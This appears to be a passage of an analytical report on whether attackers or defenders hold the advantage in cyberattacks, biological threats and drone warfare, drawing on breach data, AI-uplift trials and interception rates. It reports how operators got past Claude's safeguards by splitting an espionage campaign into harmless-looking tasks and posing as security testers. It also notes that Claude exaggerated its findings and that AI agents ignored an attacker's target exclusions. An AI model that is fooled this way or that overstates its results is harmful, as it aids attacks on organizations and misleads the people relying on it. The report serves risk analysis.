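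The premise that defenders cannot reach full coverage is partly right. Nobody can patch a zero-day, and zero-days make up perhaps a quarter to two-fifths of the flaws that attackers use. Full coverage of the rest is possible but uncommon. Delays in patching are worrying because, in Cosandal and colleagues' model, a few long-neglected flaws attract most of the attacks.

### What the breach totals show

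No one counts every breach, but Verizon, a telecommunications company that also sells security services, collects cases from almost a hundred sources, including police forces, insurers and investigators. Its 2026 report covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries between October 2024 and November 2025, the most it has examined. Verizon examines more cases every year, so the higher total is weak evidence that crime is growing, and the proportions are more useful.

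Ransomware was involved in 48 percent of the breaches, or roughly 10,600 cases, up from 44 percent a year earlier. But 69 percent of ransomware victims did not pay, and the median payment fell from $150,000 to about $140,000. Many organizations can evidently survive an attack without the attacker's help. That could change, since Kutscher reports that ransomware groups now target backups and the systems victims would use to rebuild.

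Exploited flaws were the most common way in, at 31 percent of breaches in Verizon's data and 32 percent in Kutscher's, so a company with perfect patching would still be exposed to about two-thirds of breaches. Mistakes or misplaced trust played a part in 62 percent of the breaches in Verizon's data, and in 11 percent of the intrusions in Mandiant's cases, criminals persuaded victims over the phone to give them access. AI-written patches don't stop attackers from exploiting staff in these ways.

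Defenders also have less time to react once an attacker gets in. Some criminals specialize in breaking in and then pass the access to another group, which steals the data or locks the machines. The median time before the second group took over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now installs the second group's tools during the break-in. A minor alert that a security team could once have left for a few hours may now be the only warning it gets.

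Neither data set shows AI causing many of these breaches. Kutscher does not consider 2025 "the year where breaches were the direct result of AI" and blames most intrusions on ordinary human and organizational failures. Verizon found that the median attacker used AI for help with 15 known techniques, and that less than 2.5 percent of the AI-assisted malware used uncommon methods. Both data sets end in 2025, however, so they don't cover attacks that used the much stronger models of 2026.

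### Two campaigns that AI mostly ran

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered a Chinese state-sponsored spying campaign in which Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group behind it targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into "a handful" of them.

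Human operators chose the targets, approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to breaking in, and decided which stolen data to keep. Claude did the rest, and in one part of the operation it worked for one to four hours while human review took two to ten minutes. The operators got past Claude's training by giving it small tasks that looked harmless and pretending to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defenses. They had to check Claude's results because it exaggerated its findings.

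Anthropic investigated for ten days, banned the accounts and notified the victims. It is the only source for most of this account, and it sells the model the group misused and the tools it recommends for defense. It could not see whether the group also used other companies' models. But an AI company has little to gain from exaggerating how easily criminals fooled its product, and Anthropic disclosed a low success rate.

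The second campaign was much broader. PaperCut, which makes software that manages printing in schools and offices, published emergency patches for two flaws on August 27, 2026, when some attackers were already using them, according to SC Media (2026). Four days later, an attacker who probably speaks Russian began building an attack from the published information. GreyNoise (2026), a company that sells information about internet attacks, had been watching one of the attacker's servers since July and found that the attacker went from an empty workspace to a first real victim in just under four hours.

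The following morning the attacker launched hundreds of AI agents, which ran on a DeepSeek model and used a tool from OpenAI that lets a model operate a computer. The agents broke into 11 organizations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By September 2 they had compromised at least 440 systems in 48 countries. GreyNoise could identify 395 of the organizations that owned them, but not all. Almost half of the systems were in education.

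GreyNoise also recorded how far the attacker got in each place:

| Stage reached | Systems | Share of the 440 |
|---|---|---|
| Broke into the print server | 440 | 100% |
| Collected passwords | 280 | 64% |
| Collected deeper secrets from the server or network | 147 | 33% |
| Took control of the organization's whole network | 12 | 3% |

An attacker using the same tools and the same flaw gained full control in only 3 percent of cases, which is the best field evidence for the idea that one way in is often not enough. But GreyNoise notes that the attacker did not follow up on every break-in and may have meant to sell the access to others. When the agents did take over a network, they needed between five and 144 minutes. The 3 percent may therefore only be the share the attacker had taken over when GreyNoise last looked, and it may have been able to take over a much larger share.

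Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* (2026) reports a separate investigation of the same campaign, so the main facts are fairly secure. Blackpoint, which also sells security services, found that the attacker's software could handle 200 targets at once and retry failed ones up to 100 times. It concluded that AI had contributed no new technique but had greatly reduced the human work. This fits Herley's account of why most weak targets used to be safe, since nobody would have paid skilled hackers to attack hundreds of school print servers by hand.

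The campaign also showed how a defender can avoid being the weakest link. Anyone who installed the patch within four days was safe from this attacker, though not from the earlier ones. An ordinary web firewall stopped the agents in one case.

The attacker had less control over its agents than its speed suggests. It gave them a list of 28 countries to avoid, including Russia and China, but GreyNoise's figures show 20 compromised systems in eight of those countries, including China and Kazakhstan. Nobody knows why the agents ignored the list.

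### Who can run such a campaign

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that the 2025 group's way of working has since "proliferated across every class of actors we investigated". The cases include a spying operation linked to Russia, criminals who steal data for ransom, and a politically motivated hacker using stolen access to AI models. Each attacked many victims in a campaign that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier. Free software now reproduces much of the setup that the 2025 group built.

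The Russian-linked operation also got around defenders' practice of sharing descriptions of attackers' tools. Its AI agents watched for security products to begin recognizing its malware, then changed the malware until the products no longer recognized it.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were the most notable, so they show what is possible but not how common it is. Anthropic (2026) also analyzed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that the most dangerous users now stood out more for how well they organized AI agents than for their technical skill. Because this count includes only people one company caught, it is a minimum for the number of attackers, not an estimate of the total.

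Still, the premise that capability spreads has the strongest support of the four. A state group did something with one company's model in September 2025, and within a year a criminal did it on a larger scale with another company's model. None of the hacking cases Anthropic describes involved its strongest models.

### The worst cases so far

The costliest cyberattack on record began in June 2017, when Russian military hackers hid destructive code, later called NotPetya, in an update to accounting software made by a small Ukrainian company. NotPetya looked like ransomware, but paying could not restore the files. It spread by itself between machines, partly through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched three months earlier, and reached other countries within hours.

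The White House estimated the damage from the 2017 NotPetya attack at more than $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk, which carried close to a fifth of the world's container trade, lost almost all its computers and up to $300 million. The drug maker Merck had to borrow vaccine doses from the US government's stockpile. The weak link was one careless supplier, which exposed thousands of organizations that had never heard of it.

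Even so, Maersk rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in about ten days, while its staff booked cargo by phone and on paper. NotPetya wiped out every copy of the directory that controls who may use which system except one in Ghana, which survived by luck because a power cut had disconnected the machine before the malware arrived. The attack cost Maersk a large sum of money and a few weeks of severe disruption.

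Other famous attacks followed a similar pattern of disruption and recovery. WannaCry, a month before NotPetya, made British hospitals cancel thousands of appointments, until a researcher found a way to switch it off. In December 2015 hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and crews restored it within about six hours by driving to the substations and closing the switches by hand.

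Cyberattacks kill people, but indirectly and in small numbers. In 2024, ransomware stopped a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals, and one hospital concluded that the wait for a result had contributed to a patient's death. Economists at the University of Minnesota estimated that ransomware attacks on American hospitals from 2016 to 2021 killed between 42 and 67 patients on Medicare, the government insurance for elderly and disabled people. That toll is serious but far below what this report counts as a catastrophic attack.

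Three reasons for this seem likely. The first is that data can usually be replaced, so victims can reinstall a wiped computer. The second is that machines that could kill people tend to have manual controls, physical safety devices and somebody standing nearby. The third is that criminals want money, spies want to stay hidden, and the governments with the best hackers can be deterred from mass killing.

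The first two reasons are properties of computers and machines, and would also hinder an attacker who wanted to kill people. The third is much less reassuring, because it could disappear as the capability spreads. In 2017 hackers reached the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant, the devices meant to shut it down before an explosion or a gas leak. The owners found out because the attackers accidentally triggered a shutdown. Nobody outside the group responsible knows what the attackers would have done next.

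### How one breach could become systemic

People who expect worse argue that every past recovery happened while most of the world was still working. Maersk, for example, could buy tens of thousands of computers and fly in engineers. Suppose a country has 200 teams that can each rebuild a hospital's network in two weeks. If an attack hits 50 hospitals, all of them are running again in two weeks. If it hits 2,000, the last ones wait 20 weeks, even though the damage to each hospital is the same.

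Machines that share software can fail at the same time. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines in a few hours and grounded flights around the world. A repair was available the same day, although staff had to apply it to many machines by hand. An attacker who controlled the update could have erased the machines instead.

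In 2020 Russian spies hid malicious code in an update from the software company SolarWinds, and about 18,000 customers installed it. The spies used this access to break into only about a hundred companies and nine US federal agencies, because they wanted information and needed to stay unnoticed. An attacker who wanted to cause damage would not have had those reasons to limit the number of victims.

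The share of breaches in Verizon's data that involved a supplier or another outside company rose from about 30 percent to 48 percent in a year. In one case from Anthropic's 2026 report, a criminal broke into a company that provides software over the internet and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Another case in the report affected thousands of customers.

Power grids are the most worrying case, because reinstalling software can't repair damaged equipment. In 2007 US government researchers destroyed a large diesel generator in a test by sending commands that connected it to the grid at the wrong moments. Large transformers can take more than a year to replace. A months-long national blackout would stop water pumps, hospitals and food distribution, and could plausibly kill far more people than any cyberattack has so far.

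There are good reasons to doubt that an attacker could do this. A national grid has many operators with different equipment, so damaging enough of it at once would take many separate successes, and each additional one required would lower the attacker's odds. The CrowdStrike case is frightening because so many organizations ran the same software, but generators and transformers are much less uniform. The danger is greater where utilities buy their control systems from a few suppliers, or let one supplier maintain them remotely. One breach could therefore become systemic, but probably only through something that many critical operators share, and governments could list these shared dependencies.

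### Does attack have the advantage?

Most writers on cyber conflict have thought that attackers have the advantage. Lohn cites the Pentagon and the scholar Jason Healey of Columbia University as examples, but adds that there is no consensus. Healey argues that attackers can keep winning across the internet as a whole even if many organizations defend themselves well, since there is always somebody else to attack. He favors defenses that work at scale, such as automatic updates, which protect millions of people without requiring them to do anything.

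Rebecca Slayton disagreed with any general claim of this kind in a 2017 article in *International Security*. She argued that the balance between attack and defense depends on the skills of the particular organizations on each side and on the attacker's goal. Attackers often win because defenders manage their systems badly and because stealing a file is simple. Causing a precise physical effect is much harder and more expensive.

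Her main case was Stuxnet, the code that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant and that people usually attribute to the United States and Israel. She found that the attackers very likely spent much more on it than Iran spent defending and repairing its systems. But she also estimated that both sides valued their goals at about a hundred times what they spent, so the higher cost probably did not deter the attackers.

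Lohn's survey is closer to Slayton's view. He collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, along with 48 claims about the character of cyber conflict, and concluded that AI will help each side in some ways. He also cautions against expecting a single number for the balance between them, because published estimates of what an offensive operation costs differ by a factor of a million. The balance also depends on how success is measured, since attackers can do well at stealing information while achieving little on a battlefield, as Russian hackers did in Ukraine.

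The field data fit both Slayton's and Healey's views, even though the two disagree. Each PaperCut customer could have avoided a break-in by installing a patch within four days, which is Slayton's point about management. Hundreds did not, and an attacker who didn't care which school to break into was bound to find some unpatched ones, which is Healey's point. The risk of catastrophe depends on whether the organization that fails to patch is a school or a supplier that runs the controls of many power plants.

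Slayton's finding about physical attacks may not last. If sabotage is expensive because it takes a large, skilled organization, AI could make it cheaper by supplying the skill. A model has already completed AISI's simulated attack on industrial controls, though the simulation had no engineer to notice a problem and turn the equipment off.

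## Evidence from biological threats

Biology is the strongest case for the weakest-link argument because a contagious disease keeps spreading without further help from the attacker. The PaperCut attacker had to break into each of 440 systems, while somebody who started an epidemic would only have to infect the first few people. The harm would then depend mostly on how well the disease spreads, and hardly at all on the attacker's budget. Defenders also respond slowly. The first COVID-19 vaccines were developed in record time, but they still reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and much of the world waited far longer.

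Researchers at RAND, an American research organization, made this case in detail in 2025. They found five asymmetries between attackers and defenders, four of which favor the attacker. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (Turner, 2025) summarizes them, and the last column of the table adds a limit to each.

| Asymmetry | Side it favors | RAND's reason | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Attacker | Germs multiply faster than people can develop and distribute vaccines | Isolation, respirators and cleaner air don't have to wait for a vaccine |
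| Cost | Attacker | Making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while protecting a population costs billions | The same billions also protect against natural epidemics |
| Number of threats | Attacker | There are over 1,500 known human pathogens, and the attacker needs only one | Most cannot cause a pandemic, and some defenses work against many of them |
| Tolerance for failure | Attacker | Attackers can try again, but one defensive failure could be catastrophic | Defenders can still stop an outbreak after it starts |
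| Access to tools and knowledge | Defender | Governments and companies have more money and staff, and don't have to work in secret | The lead may shrink as biotechnology gets cheaper |

A four-to-one count of asymmetries doesn't settle the balance, since a single one could outweigh the rest. Tolerance for failure matters most here because it is the asymmetry that the weakest-link argument describes. The claim that one failure is enough is only partly true for an epidemic.

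### Why an outbreak can die out

A disease's reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects. R0 is the value of R when nobody is immune and nobody takes precautions. If R0 is 3, one case leads to three, then nine, then 27. If R is below 1, each round of infections is smaller than the last on average, and the outbreak dies out.

Suppose a vaccine fully protects a share c of the population, chosen at random. Infected people meet as many others as before but can infect only the unprotected ones, so:

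R = R0 × (1 − c)

R falls below 1 when c is greater than 1 − 1/R0. That threshold is two-thirds for an R0 of 3, 80 percent for an R0 of 5 and 90 percent for an R0 of 10. The table uses an R0 of 3 and a country of ten million people who don't change their behavior during the outbreak. The rows with R above 1 assume that the outbreak doesn't die out by chance in its first days.

| Share protected | R | People infected after one case arrives |
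|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 9.4 million |
| One-third | 2 | 5.3 million |
| 50% | 1.5 | 2.9 million |
| 60% | 1.2 | 1.3 million |
| 70% | 0.9 | about 10 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 2 or 3 |

With 70 percent of people protected, three million are still unprotected, but an attacker who infected one of them would cause only about ten cases. Among the hundred DNA companies, a single lapse would have been enough for an attacker.

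Partial measures also combine. If vaccination, isolating the sick and cleaner air each cut transmission by a third, independently of one another, R falls from 3 to 3 × (2/3)³, or about 0.89. That is low enough to end the outbreak, though none of the three would do so alone. In Hirshleifer's terms, combining measures this way is closer to the ordinary rule than to the weakest-link rule.

Weak links remain where unprotected people live close together. If 70 percent of a country's people are protected but a town of 20,000 has no protection, R in that town is still 3, and about 19,000 residents could catch the disease. People who carry it elsewhere would start outbreaks averaging only about ten cases each.

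A germ that doesn't pass between people has an R of 0 and harms only those exposed to the original release, as with the anthrax letters. Such an attack could still kill many people, but it is weak evidence for the claim that one successful attack reaches everyone.

### What can defeat the threshold

Speed is the most serious problem, because defenders have to reach the threshold before the disease has spread widely. The governments of several rich countries have endorsed a target of having a new vaccine ready in 100 days, which is enough time for 20 rounds of infection if each takes five days. With R at 3, a single case would lead to about 3.5 billion cases in the twentieth round if that many people were left to infect, so the epidemic would be nearly over before the vaccine arrived. With R at 1.5, the twentieth round would have about 3,300 cases, and with R at 1.2, about 40. Measures that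 fail to bring R below 1 can therefore still slow the epidemic enough for a vaccine to arrive in time, provided people adopt them early. Early adoption is hard if the disease spreads before its victims feel ill.

A disease can also change so that existing immunity works less well. Suppose R0 is 3 and 80 percent of people have had a vaccine that prevents 95 percent of infections, which gives an R of 0.72. If a new variant cuts the vaccine's effectiveness to 60 percent, R rises to 1.56 and the outbreak grows, even though vaccination rates haven't changed. The omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus spread quickly in late 2021 through countries where most adults were vaccinated. AI might one day help somebody produce such a change deliberately. Bengio and colleagues report that a biological AI model has already generated a heavily modified virus from scratch, although it infects only bacteria.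 Respirators and isolation would keep working against a new variant because they don't depend on immunity.

If R is already below 1, the harm from several simultaneous releases grows only in proportion to the attacker's effort. At an R of 0.9, a thousand separate introductions lead to about 10,000 cases. The danger is greater if R is low only because of something scarce, such as staff who trace each patient's contacts. If those staff can handle 2,000 cases and 10,000 appear, tracing breaks down and R may rise above 1 for the whole country. If the releases involve different diseases, each disease would also need its own vaccine.

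### Why biological attacks have been rare

Nobody is known to have started a pandemic on purpose, and few groups have tried to cause mass illness. Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known group to have had the will, the money and some of the expertise to do so. The cult had about 10,000 members in Japan, assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars and several trained scientists. In the early 1990s it tried repeatedly to spread disease in and around Tokyo, but as far as anyone knows it made nobody ill. Its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people.

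Aum's failures show that money and scientific training were not enough for a successful biological attack. But they also fit the asymmetry in tolerance for failure, because the cult could fail repeatedly without anyone stopping it. The authorities learned of its biological attempts only after the subway attack.

State programs were much larger. The Soviet Union's program employed tens of thousands of people over several decades, and an accidental leak from one of its plants in 1979 killed at least 66. Even so, outsiders know little about how well such weapons would work in war. *Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory whose participants noted that tests don't adequately simulate real use.

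Much of what those large staffs supplied was tacit knowledge, practical skill that can't be fully written down and that people learn by working beside somebody who has it. The biodefense scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who interviewed former weapons scientists, found that one Soviet plant could take years to reproduce another's results, even with written instructions and help from experienced staff. She also argued that organization matters as much as science, and that secrecy makes it harder for people to learn from one another's mistakes.

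Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. One of their examples is a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemistry to make a bomb. The case shows that a determined person can learn difficult work without joining a large program. It is weaker evidence about biology, where living material can die or become contaminated. People who try such work alone and fail also rarely become case studies.

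The Livermore participants concluded that the near-total absence of biological attacks "has no good explanation". They suggested that the taboo may be stronger than people presume and that other weapons may look more promising. They were more confident about terrorists, because most terrorist groups want a dramatic attack that the public immediately connects with their cause, and an outbreak may not look like an attack. Apocalyptic groups are more likely to want such a weapon, but they are usually too small to develop one. Participants expected this to remain true despite AI, because a usable weapon requires many different skills.

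One of the workshop's main conclusions is that technical barriers seem low, but its panel on terrorism thought they were too high for individuals and small groups. Both can be right if the barriers are low for states and high for cults. In that case, lack of skill holds back the groups most likely to want a catastrophe, and AI might supply that skill.

### The trial with laboratory novices

Active Site, a research organization in Massachusetts, has run the largest test of whether AI supplies that skill. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Over eight weeks, the participants worked on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus, using a harmless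 one.

The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

| Result | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
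| Kept cells growing | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Kept cells growing, among those who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference in the first row is one person and could easily be chance. Only the difference in the last row is statistically significant, but that comparison leaves out people who dropped out, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison of everyone. AI users also finished the cell task about six days earlier.

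Because so few people completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI either lowering the chance of success or more than doubling it.

The same analysis estimated that AI made the whole sequence of three core tasks only 1.3 times as likely to succeed, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. One might expect a gain of almost three times if AI made each task 1.4 times as likely to succeed. The models gave good instructions for growing cells, which more than half the participants managed without AI, but often made mistakes on a harder step. This fits Sandberg and Nelson's risk-chain model, in which help that misses the hardest step raises the overall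 chance of success only a little.

The trial could also have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 percent of participants to finish the core tasks without AI and 40 percent with it. At the much lower rates they observed, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The results probably understate what later models can do. The trial used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues note that newer systems specialized in biology make far fewer errors of the kind that hindered participants. Users are also becoming more skilled. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to examine. But the trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants had a fully equipped and stocked laboratory and never had to join the tasks into one continuous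 process. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as an estimate of the worst case.

Newer evidence of this quality is scarce because such trials are slow. Six months passed between the trial's last session and publication. One of the trial's authors, writing for the AI testing organization METR (2026), notes that in-depth studies often don't fit into commercial release cycles.

AI helps novices much more with written questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI answered about four times as accurately as novices with only the internet. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But they did worse than the AI models alone, so they didn't get all the help the models could give. Better models, or users who learn to ask better questions, could close some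 of that gap.

### What AI developers have found

The leading AI companies have set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI treated GPT-5 Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as "High capability" in biology, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off an early warning for a similar threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic acted as a precaution, without definitive evidence that their models had reached the thresholds.

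Anthropic also tested experts in 2026. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, reports a trial in which 33 biologists with doctoral-level training wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. The plans scored an average of 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, a statistically significant difference. Reviewers judged that even the best plans were not fully workable. In a 2024 OpenAI test, experts also scored higher with AI, gaining 0.88 points on a ten-point accuracy scale, while students gained 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant.

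These tests measured plans on paper, where tacit knowledge counts for little. There seems to be no published laboratory trial of AI help for trained biologists, a serious gap because they need the least help to become dangerous. Bengio and colleagues explain that part of the difficulty is legal, since testing AI on real weapons work might break national laws or the treaty that bans biological weapons, so researchers use harmless substitutes.

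The companies' thresholds cover only their own models. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey that found safeguards in only 3 percent of 375 AI tools designed for biology. In another study they cite, 23 percent of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and more than half of those were fully open source. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) add that the techniques that make general models refuse harmful requests transfer poorly to biological models. They also stress that the risk depends on the user's expertise, intent and access to a laboratory.

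The lead author on a RAND plan to prevent AI-assisted biological attacks said in August 2026 that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed" (Axios, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026). This fits the test results described here, which show that AI is increasingly helpful with planning but give little proof that it helps with lab work.

### Whether biology favors the attacker

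Bengio and colleagues write in the *International AI Safety Report* that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may tilt the balance further, but they attribute this to one study. Moulange is firmer, calling biology "offence-dominant" in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*. He was a member of the report's writing group and relies on the same RAND paper that Turner summarizes, so these sources do not independently confirm one another. They are judging the structure of the problem and give no data on how often attacks succeed.

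The Course Correct's objection to speaking of a single balance also applies to biology, where the balance depends heavily on the attacker's objective. Causing some illness is fairly easy, as the Oregon salad bar poisonings showed, but nobody has shown that a small group could kill millions.

In RAND's cost comparison, defenders may have to spend ten thousand times as much as an attacker. A ratio that high is a reason to expect that somebody could afford to attack, but defenders may still be able to afford to stop the outbreak. COVID-19 cost the world economy trillions of dollars, so spending billions on protection can be worthwhile.

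The Livermore participants were more optimistic about technology than about government. They generally thought new technologies, including AI, were a net benefit for defense against bioterrorism, partly because they speed up vaccine and drug development. Buchanan and colleagues add that the tools for a strong defense largely exist, but nobody has yet combined them into a working system, and the United States has been standing down some of its biosecurity institutions. A country could therefore have all the tools it needs to push R below 1 but use them too late.

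The case for an attacker's advantage is strongest in the first weeks after a release, when few people are immune and nobody may know that an attack has happened. It is weaker for the stages before a release, where Aum failed, and for the months after it, when many partial measures can add up. The most useful preparations are therefore those that work early and against any disease, such as monitoring for unusual outbreaks, stockpiling respirators and cleaning indoor air.

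Preparation can also discourage an attack by making it less likely to succeed. Axios reports that the RAND plan treats public health preparedness as a form of deterrence. This deterrence by denial would work best against groups that care whether their weapons succeed, and less well against an attacker who would accept a small chance of causing a pandemic.

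## Evidence from drones, missiles and terrorism

Someone has to build every drone and missile and get it to its target, whereas germs copy themselves. Doing ten times the damage therefore takes roughly ten times as many weapons, and each one gives the defender another chance to stop it. Attackers can still choose where to strike, so physical attacks are a good test of how much that choice helps them without self-replication.

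### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked Russia's long-range bombers with small drones it had smuggled into Russia in trucks. Ukraine said it launched 117 drones at four air bases from containers near the targets, according to the South China Morning Post. One of the bases, Belaya, is in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometers from Ukraine. Air defenses designed to detect aircraft and missiles arriving from far away have little time to react to a drone that takes off near the runway.

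Accounts of the damage differ widely:

| Who made the claim | Aircraft | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 41 destroyed or damaged | $7 billion |
| US officials | Up to 20 hit, about 10 of them destroyed | No figure |
| Russia | 11 lost | $26 million |

The American figures come from Reuters' *Exclusive-Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025) and the others from TechRadar's *One year ago, Ukraine launched Operation Spiderweb to destroy billions of dollars* (2026). The American and Russian counts of destroyed planes nearly agree, so most of the dispute is probably about damaged ones. Russia's cost figure of $26 million is hard to believe, because it values each lost aircraft at about $2.4 million. But even that figure is more than $200,000 per drone, many times what a small drone costs.

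The attack is a clear example of the asymmetry of many targets, since Russia had far more airfields than it could guard against a threat from just outside the fence. It also shows that one successful attack can leave most of a fleet able to fly. Ukraine claimed to have hit 34 percent of Russia's cruise-missile carriers, a figure that Air Data News notes nobody has independently verified. If 41 aircraft were 34 percent, the fleet had about 120, and the American estimate implies that Ukraine destroyed about 8 percent of it.

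The attack is weaker evidence about what small groups can do. President Zelensky said the operation took more than 18 months to prepare and used about as many operators as drones. A terrorist cell of five people can't mount an operation of that size the way a state intelligence service can.

### What it costs to stop a drone

Ukraine has the opposite problem at home, where Russia attacks its cities with Shaheds, which are Iranian-designed long-range drones. Air Force Times (2026) reported in March that a Shahed cost Russia as little as $35,000, while a Patriot interceptor missile cost over $3 million, about 85 times as much. Patriots are also scarce. According to Just Security, Lockheed Martin made about 600 of the most advanced type in a year, and Ukraine used about 700 in four winter months.

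Ukraine responded with drones that intercept other drones. These interceptors cost $3,000 to $5,000 each and succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. At $5,000 each and a 60 percent success rate, stopping one Shahed costs about $8,300 on average, less than a quarter of the Shahed's price. By February 2026, interceptors accounted for more than 70 percent of the Shaheds that Ukraine shot down over Kyiv.

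These prices leave out radars, crews and the value of what the drone would have hit. Using a $3 million missile to save a $50 million power transformer makes sense, as long as the defender doesn't run out of missiles.

Interception also makes each successful strike more expensive for the attacker:

cost per drone that gets through = price of a drone / (1 − share stopped)

If the defender stops 90 percent of $35,000 drones, each one that gets through costs the attacker $350,000. At 95 percent, the cost doubles to $700,000. *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, estimates that Russia pays roughly $350,000 for each target it strikes with Shahed drones. Russia's most cost-effective missile costs around $1 million per target. Good defenses therefore raise the cost of drone strikes, but Russia still pays less per target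 with drones than with missiles.

Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026), in *A war of drones*, tracked launches and interceptions through the year and found that Ukraine gained the upper hand in spring, after which Russian attacks declined. Russia then launched much faster, jet-powered drones, around 350 in June and 1,500 in July. The share that Ukraine stopped fell, and Ukrainian manufacturers had to design and mass-produce new interceptors.

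The table shows how rates varied with the weapon and the defender. Governments at war supplied nearly all of the underlying figures.

| Defender and period | Weapon | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Israel, June 2025 | Ballistic missiles | 86% |
| United Arab Emirates, early March 2026 | Drones | 93% |
| United Arab Emirates, early March 2026 | Ballistic missiles | 92% |
| Ukraine, October 2026 | Conventional Shaheds | 89% |
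| Ukraine, October 2026 | Jet-powered Shaheds | 66% |
| Ukraine, November 22–28, 2026 | Jet-powered Shaheds | 77% |
| Ukraine, September to November 2026 | Ballistic and hypersonic missiles | 8% |

Russia launched 6,473 Shahed drones in October and Ukraine destroyed 4,859, leaving 1,614, or more than 50 a day, according to Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026). In November, Ukraine shot down 83% of Russian drones, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. Vivdych's *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (2026) reports that Ukraine failed to stop 255 jet-powered drones that week, compared with about 70 of all other kinds. Jet-powered drones were about 60 percent of the launches but nearly 80 percent of the failures, so an average over all drones overstates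 how well Ukraine stops the jet-powered ones.

Ukraine's 8 percent interception rate for ballistic missiles comes from The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026), which cites a count by the Kyiv Post. Ballistic missiles are much faster than drones, and few weapons can stop them. But Israel, which was well supplied, had an 86 percent success rate, according to FDD's *Israeli Assessment of Recent Conflict With Iran Reveals 86 Percent Success Rate* (2025), so Ukraine's shortage of interceptors probably explains much of the difference.

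The Emirati interception rates, calculated from counts in Gulf News' *UAE air defences destroy 6 ballistic missiles and 125 Iranian drones*, need careful interpretation. Of the 15 missiles that the Emirates did not shoot down, 13 fell into the sea and two landed in the country. Janes, a defense publisher, noted that if the Emirates had not tried to intercept the missiles heading for the sea, the government's first reports implied an unprecedented 100 percent interception rate. Governments have reason to reassure their citizens, but Ukraine has little reason to hide a low rate because it is asking its allies for more interceptors.

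Distance also matters. According to the Institute for the Study of War (2025), Iranian drones took roughly nine hours to reach Israel, which gave Israeli pilots ample time to intercept them. Russia had almost no time to intercept the drones that Ukraine had smuggled into the country.

Defenders can also reduce the number of drone attacks by bombing the factories that make the drones. According to DefenseScoop (2026), American officials said in April 2026 that they had hit every Iranian factory that made Shaheds. The officials were describing their own success, and a factory that has been hit may still work. Once an AI model is published, nobody has a comparable way to reduce the number of attacks that use it.

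### Why defending a country is harder than defending a site

Suppose an enemy has 100 missiles and the defender fires two interceptors at each. Protecting one air base takes 200 interceptors. If the interceptors have a short range and the enemy can aim all its missiles at any one of 50 cities, each city needs its own 200, for a total of 10,000. At $3 million per interceptor, the cost rises from $600 million to $30 billion, even though the enemy still has only 100 missiles.

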